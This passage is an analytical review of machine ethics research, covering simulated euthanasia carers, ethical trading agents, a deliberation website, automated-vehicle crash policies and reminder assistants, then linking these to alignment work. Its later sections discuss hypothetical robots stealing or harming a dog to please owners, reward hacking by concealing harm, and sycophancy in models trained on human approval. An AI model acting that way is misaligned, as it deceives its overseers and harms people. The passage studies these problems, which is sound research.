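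The demonstration has three simulated carers, each with a terminally ill patient who meets the usual conditions for voluntary euthanasia. N1 believes that it may never kill anyone, and gives its patient medicine. N2 supports voluntary euthanasia and gives its patient a lethal dose. N3 believes that people may treat their bodies as they please if the motive is self-preservation, and it waits for the user's input. The user first tells N3 that if it were N2, it would have given the lethal dose. N3 does nothing. The user then tells N3 that if it were N1, it would have given the patient medicine, and N3 gives the medicine.

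Before acting, N3 has a theorem prover compare its beliefs with those of the colleague. Two agents match unless a belief of one contradicts a belief of the other. If they match, N3 has a duty to do what the user described. The prover reaches its results as follows:

- N2 believes that a patient ought to consent to die in order to qualify for euthanasia.
- N3 believes that nobody can be obliged to do something that leads to their own death. Consenting leads to death here, so the patient cannot be obliged to consent.
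- These beliefs contradict each other, so N3 and N2 do not match and N3 ignores the suggestion of a lethal dose.
- N1 believes that it is never obliged to kill. Nothing in N3's beliefs contradicts this, so the two match and N3 must give the medicine.

N3 thus refuses to give the lethal dose even though it does not believe that killing the patient would be wrong. Its refusal depends on the strange premise that a patient has a duty to consent to voluntary euthanasia. If N2 believed only that the patient may consent, the contradiction would disappear, and N3 would have a duty to give the dose. N1's absolute ban on killing also becomes much weaker in the formal version, which rules out only an obligation to kill, so an agent may still be free to do so.

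A lack of contradiction between beliefs is a weak standard for borrowing someone's duties. An agent with few beliefs matches almost anyone, and an agent with none would give the medicine or the lethal dose depending on which colleague the user mentioned. Under this rule, N3 also accepts whatever the user says the colleague would do. If the user told N3 that N1 would have taken away the patient's food, N3 would acquire a duty to do that. Conversely, an irrelevant disagreement could prevent a match, because the formula covers all beliefs, although Bringsjord and colleagues say only those related to the action should count. It would be safer to require N3 to derive the action from beliefs it shares with its colleague.

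The formula for N3's central belief also has "and" where it needs "implies". Read literally, it means that every action leads to the agent's death and that no action is ever obligatory, including giving the medicine. Louise Dennis, whose smart home example depended on a similar mistake, calls for separate checks on such hand-written knowledge in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023).

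The laboratory later returned to methods based on proof. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes a four-step method in which engineers choose an ethical theory, automate proofs of what is ethical under it, build this reasoning into a robot's operating system, and install the system in the robot. They use the operating system because safeguards added on top restrict only obviously dangerous abilities and leave room for unforeseen unethical behaviour. Contradictions no longer halt the agent. An adjudicator agent weighs the arguments for incompatible reports from other agents and gives people a recommendation with a justification.

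Nallur objects to the first of these steps. More than one ethical principle may apply in real cases, so choosing a theory beforehand leaves out part of the problem. For instance, a robot that lets relatives visit an elderly person by video has to balance a carer's need to see the patient against the patient's privacy in the bedroom. Nallur would have the robot follow whichever principle the people affected prefer in that kind of case. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede that the main ethical theories contradict one another, and say they have no solution to recommend yet.

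### Whether machines should reason about morals

Some researchers, including Aimee van Wynsberghe, a member of EDIA's programme committee, think that nobody should build such agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that supporters of machine ethics have not justified their project. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions without human input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety. They also cite Joanna Bryson, another committee member, who argues that robots should remain in people's service and that designers should avoid making them moral agents.

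Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will work where lives are at stake, but deny that such robots need a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller may be having a heart attack, but leaves the decision to the operator. For machines that could hurt someone, they recommend ordinary safety features, such as the guard on a lawn mower, or limits on where people may use them. They think calling a robot "moral" misleads users into believing that it cares about them. They also find it inconsistent to say both that robots need morals because they are unpredictable and that morals will make people trust them. They call for a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills.

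Formosa and Ryan (2021), in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but describe three kinds of cases where safety is not enough. A robot that is merely safe will not push anyone into a river, but it also will not rescue someone who has fallen in. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine must decide whose safety comes first. A care robot built only for safety might insist that patients take their medicine, even if they have chosen to refuse it. Formosa and Ryan therefore reject a general verdict for or against moral machines and want to judge each use in context.

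Their argument also assumes, as they state, that handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. This is plausible for a car in an emergency, when a driver has no time to think, but much less so when someone refuses a pill, since the robot can usually call a nurse. The case for leaving a decision to a machine is even weaker for euthanasia, and the carers in the 2016 demonstration are best taken as an exercise in logic.

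In the trading experiment, a simple list of banned shares would have kept the ethical trader away from EDF just as well. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) partly answer this objection in their workshop slides, *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management*. If designers build ethical limits directly into an agent's behaviour, they argue, the agent cannot distinguish its ethics from its operating procedures. An agent with explicit ethical rules can work out how to behave in unexpected situations, and people can interact with it more easily. These are advantages over a list, but the experiment did not test them.

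In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Poulsen, Byford and colleagues also reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, each separately. They all think the research is worthwhile but agree on little else, including the reasons for it. Poulsen wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values, but only within preset situations, and sees no need for moral reasoning in a surgical robot. Susan and Michael Anderson would keep people in charge where the ethics is disputed, and would blame designers and builders for a machine's misconduct. Alan Winfield treats moral machines as a scientific experiment and doubts that using them in the real world would be wise.

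*Ethics by Design*, which reports on the discussion at PRIMA 2017, takes a middle position. Virginia Dignum and her co-authors expect machines to need explicit ethical reasoning only in special circumstances, such as when ethical principles conflict or when a system has to go beyond preset limits. Otherwise a person can supervise the machine, or engineers can design its surroundings so that it has no moral decisions to make, as on a road that controls the vehicles using it. They would require proof or certification that a machine is capable of moral judgement, which people are usually presumed to be, but they admit that nobody has a clear idea of what that proof would be. They insist that accountability stays with the people who design, deploy or use the system.

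Nallur and colleagues also hold that people cannot give up this responsibility, but they leave open whether anyone should build artificial moral agents. They disagree among themselves about whether such agents already exist. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu present the existence of such agents as a theorem that follows from their definitions of an agent, a moral agent and free will. Nallur and Dennis accept the derivation but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by these terms.

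Much of this dispute is about what "moral agent" means. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a demanding sense, in which artificial moral agents have rights and responsibilities, from a looser one borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of rights and responsibilities do not arise. EDIA's traders and carers are moral agents only in the looser sense. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* presents an objection from virtue ethics that a machine, however well it behaves, cannot act for the right reasons because it lacks the necessary experience. This is a reason not to call the traders virtuous, but it does not affect whether their rules are useful. The question now extends to language models, for which *Black Box Deployed* (2025) offers functional criteria of moral agency.

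### Agents that judge and train other agents

In the 2016 market, each ethical trader judged only its own options. Cointe and colleagues planned to let agents judge each other as well, so that an authority could monitor a market or a fund could deal only with traders whose behaviour it found ethical. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* carries out part of this plan, again using asset management as the example. Each agent applies its moral rules and principles to the behaviour of others, forms an image of their ethics, and uses it to decide how far to trust them and whether to cooperate. An agent that breaks moral rules may therefore lose partners. But each agent judges by its own standards, so traders with different morals could distrust each other even if they all followed their own rules.

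*Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique* (2021), from a French project, trains learning agents to distribute energy in a simulated smart grid by having judging agents evaluate them against explicit rules. The learners came to comply with these rules, even when the rules changed during the experiment. Because the judges are separate from the learners, several judges can assess the same learner from different points of view, and people without technical expertise can understand a judge more easily than a learning algorithm. The rules still come from designers, whereas other methods learn values from people.

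Training alone does not guarantee that a learner will follow the rules in a new situation. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes an agent that learns its tasks by trial and error but has a separate unit for moral reasoning. This unit derives the agent's obligations from explicit rules and can rank the rules when two conflict. Dedicated modules then ensure that the agent complies. The design restores the explicit priorities of the 2016 traders but shares their main limitation, which is that the agent can comply only with obligations its rules contain.

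## Studies of people, applied projects and values learned from people

The four papers in the workshop's first session start from how people decide, what they accept and how they help each other, whereas the simulated traders and carers followed moral rules written by their designers. Only one paper, on reminders for people with cognitive impairments, reports findings. The other three present an untested website, a research plan and an argument about hypothetical robots.

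### An online platform for moral debate

*MOOD*, by Verdiesen, Cligge and colleagues, describes Massive Open Online Deliberation, a website meant to organise public debates, which tend to drag on without structure on social media. Its main purpose is to separate whether people accept a proposal (social acceptance) from whether they ought to (moral acceptability). For example, if residents welcome a ban on polluting vehicles in the city centre and shopkeepers oppose it, a vote shows only which group is larger. Verdiesen and colleagues found that neither of two existing platforms, LiquidFeedback and Debate Hub, made this distinction.

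A debate on MOOD has four stages:

1. A user proposes an open question, such as what the town council should do about air quality, and has four weeks to collect ten votes for it.
2. Users suggest answers and add arguments for and against them, with a source for each fact. They also vote, and the five most popular answers go forward.
3. Users rank these answers. The software combines the rankings by comparing the answers in pairs, and an answer that beats all the others wins. Users then answer seven questions about each answer, on harm, fairness and authority.
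4. The website shows the ranking as the measure of social acceptance and the questionnaire scores as the measure of moral acceptability.

Students at Delft built the prototype in ten weeks for a design course and had not yet tested it with users. Several parts were missing, including the panels meant to check disputed facts. Anyone with several e-mail addresses could vote several times.

The measure of moral acceptability is the weakest part of the design. Its seven questions come from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to find out what matters to people when they judge right and wrong. The students reworded the questions to ask about a proposal's effects, such as whether someone would be treated differently from others, but did not test whether the new version was valid. Different treatment need not count against a proposal, since parking spaces for disabled drivers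 treat people differently on purpose. The answers are also opinions from the same participants who vote, so a majority that overlooks a minority's interests when voting can overlook them again in the questionnaire.

In *Measuring moral acceptability in E-deliberation* (2018), Verdiesen, Dignum and van den Hoven report on a trial at a citizens' event in Rotterdam in July 2017, which had 616 active participants. Participants met in groups and, following the website's four stages, discussed 65 issues in education, identity, radicalisation, social media and cooperation. For each issue they ranked four options, including doing nothing, then discussed the values at stake and ranked the options again.

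Half the participants changed their rankings, and the first choice changed on 15 of the 65 issues. One group discussed how to make educators aware of the skills children need in society. It first preferred more dialogue between schools and parents, but after the discussion preferred drama lessons on social themes with parents taking part. In a final questionnaire completed by 303 people, 77% of those who had changed their rankings said they understood the others better, compared with 60.5% of those who had not.

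These figures show that people reconsidered, but not that talking about values was the reason. Verdiesen and colleagues report no comparison group that had an ordinary debate or just ranked the options twice. The event also replaced the seven questions with the discussion of values, so the questionnaire remained untested. The website takes a simple average of the answers, even though one question is whether someone will suffer and another is whether someone will care for a vulnerable person. The average makes sense only if the website first reverses one of these two scales, and the article doesn't mention this step.

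Verdiesen and colleagues call their approach "ethics by participation" because it helps people, rather than machines, to reason about morals. This makes MOOD an outlier at a workshop on moral agents. But Mermet and Simon's proofs assume a ranking of values, and a platform like MOOD could supply one that the people affected have discussed.

### Crash decisions in automated vehicles

*Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, by Dogan, Chatila and colleagues, presents the plans of AVEthics, a project involving Paris universities, the research institute VEDECOM and the carmaker Renault. It reports no results. The project concerns a car that can no longer avoid a collision and has to distribute the risk among the people around it. Unlike a human driver, who reacts in a split second, the car follows a procedure that somebody wrote beforehand and can be asked to justify.

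The project's philosophers did not want to build in a ready-made theory, because they saw no good reason to prefer a Kantian car to a utilitarian one. They planned to give each kind of road user a number for the car to take into account, with a special value for the car itself, since its passengers might not share an ethics of self-sacrifice. They hoped this would let them rely more on particular cases than on general principles. However, they asked how a car could choose to hit a dog and spare a cyclist without a rule that human life is worth more. The numbers still depend on this rule, because whoever gives the cyclist a higher number than the dog has already applied it.

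The engineers had to allow for the possibility that the car may misidentify what it sees and that its manoeuvre may not go as planned. They intended to compare several methods of calculating with uncertain categories, and to connect a game to a driving simulator so that human drivers could face the same dilemmas. The psychologists wanted to find out whether the public would accept the car's principles. They expected this to depend on whether people trust the makers' competence and honesty and share their values. Earlier research had found that evidence of competence no longer persuades people when an issue matters morally to them.

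Four years later, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, published the method that came out of this plan. Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more severely a collision would injure that person. Every road user also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how far society wants to see that kind of person protected. A "moral profile" then settles conflicts between the passengers and everyone else. Evans and colleagues work through two profiles:

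- Risk-averse altruism protects the road user with the highest valence, unless this puts the passengers at serious risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers, unless this puts someone with a higher valence at serious risk.

In their simulated example, the car must hit another car, a pedestrian under 18 or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence. The results depend on the car's speed:

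| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h every option endangers whoever is involved, so both profiles apply their exceptions. The altruistic car protects its passengers and the egoistic car protects the pedestrian. So when lives are at stake, the profiles do the opposite of what their names suggest. Someone who chose altruism for their car would probably be appalled to learn this, so surveys on such cars should show people what each policy does in particular crashes as well as describing it. Dogan and colleagues had promised results that included the public's judgements, but the 2020 article contains no survey.

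The example also ranks people partly by age, which a German ethics commission on automated driving has ruled out. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions might leave only broad categories, such as cyclists and pedestrians. They offer a method that can accommodate many policies, and do not claim to have found the right one. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) sets out three other policies, based on utilitarianism, egalitarianism and the political philosophy of John Rawls.

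In the 2016 plan, the team called the car a "modular artificial moral agent", meaning one with a limited set of goals. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, the same team (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) discusses whether the term "artificial moral agent" suits these cars at all, and proposes a strategy that describes the risk using only predefined parameters.

### How people remind each other

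In *Processes of Reminding and Requesting in Supporting People with Special Needs*, Amrhein, Cyra and Pitsch report a field study to find out whether human ways of reminding could be a model for a virtual assistant, an animated figure on a television screen that talks to people about their appointments. They studied a German institution that supports people with cognitive impairments, many of whom live in their own homes. Over four months they repeatedly accompanied three pairs, each a client and a support worker. They also observed the institution's central office, a weekly communal breakfast, shopping trips and leisure activities. They analysed video recordings moment by moment, including where people looked and when they touched each other.

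They found that a reminder is a process rather than a single sentence, beginning when client and support worker plan an appointment together, continuing with several early reminders, and leading to an acute reminder shortly before the event. In one meeting, a support worker mentioned a Thursday one o'clock appointment four times within six minutes. Because the client had no sense of time, the support worker told her to go right after her lunch break. He then promised to remind her again on Wednesday.

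The acute reminder they describe happened at the end of a communal breakfast, when a client and her friend had a bus to catch. The friend put on his jacket, stood behind her and tapped her on the back. When she looked at him, he looked at his watch, touched her shoulder and said the bus was about to arrive. He repeated this three times at shorter and shorter intervals, always waiting for a suitable moment in her conversation. The fifth time, he interrupted. She answered that she didn't have to take this particular bus, made sure she would see one of the researchers the following week, and then left with her friend.

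Amrhein and colleagues regard this exchange as a success because the friend got through to her and she still set her own priorities. A program that measured success by whether the user caught the bus might record the same exchange as a failure. This difference is the study's most useful lesson for designers, who can measure punctuality much more easily than autonomy.

Copying the friend's tact would be difficult because the assistant would have to follow the user's gaze and posture and recognise who else was in the room. It would need cameras and microphones in the home of someone who may not fully understand them, which Amrhein and colleagues call a serious ethical and legal issue. A simpler assistant that sometimes interrupts would be less polite but more private. They also ask whether the assistant acts for the support worker or for the client, and suggest that the screen should show who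 entered each appointment. The existing system could record appointments and give acute reminders, but not the early reminders that prepared clients for the acute ones.

The study covered three pairs from one institution and analysed two scenes in detail. This is enough to show what good reminding may involve, but not how common these practices are or whether they help clients keep more appointments. Kopp, Krämer and colleagues (2018), including Pitsch, continued the work on spoken assistants for elderly people and people with cognitive impairments.

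### Robots that form their own goals

In *What if*, Rolf and Crook consider future robots that form goals nobody planned for, either because someone gives them an unusual instruction or because the robots take the initiative. Rolf and Crook do not argue for building such robots, and they report no experiment.

In one of their examples, the owner of a household robot sends it to a cash machine. The robot was made for a single home, where it may take any object its owner wants, so it might have no concept of property and see nothing wrong with stealing the money if it cannot withdraw it. In another example, a robot notices that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner. It decides to make the owner happy by silencing the dog, and perhaps injures or kills it. Both robots act to please their owners, not out of malice, but lack moral knowledge that their designers did not think they would need.

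Rolf and Crook give three reasons why simple, fixed ethical rules would not solve this problem:

- Designers would have to foresee every situation in which the robot might form a new goal, which is as hard as listing all its goals beforehand.
- Simple rules work badly when every possible action does some harm, as in the trolley problem.
- The more situations the rules cover, the harder it becomes to keep them consistent.

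Ranking the rules partly answers the last two objections. The first objection is much stronger, because a ranking cannot include a rule that nobody thought of. Rolf and Crook add that fixed rules may reflect the designers' preferences more than those of the people who have to live with the robot.

They propose to give the robot a value function, an estimate of how much future reward each state of the world would bring. Some of the reward would be self-centred, for avoiding damage and keeping itself running. The rest would be social, for being accepted by people, empathizing with them and obeying them. The robot would learn what people approve of from their reactions. When idle, it might predict that a cake would make its owner happy and grateful, and adopt baking one as its goal. It would evaluate instructions in the same way. Obeying an order to steal cash would have some value, but the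 disapproval the robot expected could outweigh it.

It is not clear that this would save the dog. Empathy with the owner would give the robot a reason to silence the dog. The neighbours' anger would give it a reason not to, but only if it can predict that anger and has learned to care about their approval. More fundamentally, if the reward comes from being accepted, the robot loses nothing by doing harm that nobody discovers, unless its empathy happens to extend to dogs.

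Rolf and Crook concede that a robot which learned its ethics from society would be open to human moral failings. They cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which many participants followed orders to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. They write that until someone finds universal and verifiable rules of ethics, people who build robots with human-like autonomy may have to accept human-like flaws. The comparison with Milgram is awkward for their own design, which explicitly rewards obedience. Copies of the same robot might all obey an order that some of Milgram's participants would have refused.

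In a sequel with Jochen Steil, *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* (2018), Rolf and Crook went further and proposed judging machines by whether their behaviour is socially acceptable rather than ideally ethical. They argued that debating dilemmas on which people themselves disagree means asking the wrong questions. The sequel is a research roadmap and again reports no experiment.

### Value alignment research in the same years

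Rolf and Crook worked on how a machine can learn what people value. This problem was also central to value alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what people want. None of the four papers in the session cites the three best-known alignment texts of 2015 and 2016. Two of the texts may have gone uncited because they appeared in June 2016, within days of the workshop's submission deadline, but the third had been in circulation since early 2015.

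That earlier text is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. They distinguish verification (whether engineers built a system right) from validity (whether they built the right system). Mermet and Simon's proofs are clearly verification. The robot at the cash machine raises a question of validity, because it could meet its specification and still steal.

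Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described learning from people as a game between a human and a robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows this at the start. This gives the robot a reason to learn from the human's behaviour and the human a reason to teach. The researchers showed that doing the task as well as possible is not always the best way for the human to teach it.

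In the game, people's reactions are evidence of what they want, whereas for Rolf and Crook's robot, people's approval is itself part of the reward. A robot in the game would therefore gain nothing by hiding a dead dog from an owner who would have wanted the dog unharmed. But the game has only one human, so the neighbours' interests count only as far as the owner cares about them. Rolf and Crook wanted their robot to seek acceptance from other people too.

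*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, has the examples closest to Rolf and Crook's. It uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean, which is a harmful side effect, like the injury to the barking dog. It might also cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A robot that seeks approval by concealing harm does the same. Amodei and colleagues also discuss systems that meet conditions unlike those of their training, which is the household robot's difficulty at the bank. The two groups found much the same problems independently. Amodei and colleagues turned them into experiments that researchers could run on existing learning systems, while Rolf and Crook sketched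 a robot's motives.

### How developers now train values into models

Developers of language models now use people's approval as a reward, much as Rolf and Crook suggested for robots. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers from a model. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the first is then rewarded in training for answers that the second scores highly. As with the dog, the weakness is that the reward is for pleasing people and not for being right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their views to a correct one, and that models trained to predict people's preferences sometimes scored such answers higher too.

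Written principles have also returned, but in ordinary language rather than as the formal rules of the workshop. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of such principles. A model then replaced people in judging which answers were less harmful. Anthropic, the company behind this work, now trains its Claude models on documents about a constitution that sets out how they should act and why.

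Giving reasons seems to help. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing such a choice. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results on separate audits, so a good score alone is weak evidence of a model's values.

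Such successes are not yet reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Rolf and Crook's strongest objection to fixed rules therefore applies to training too. Developers cannot prepare examples for every situation, and a model that behaves well in the ones they chose may behave badly in others.
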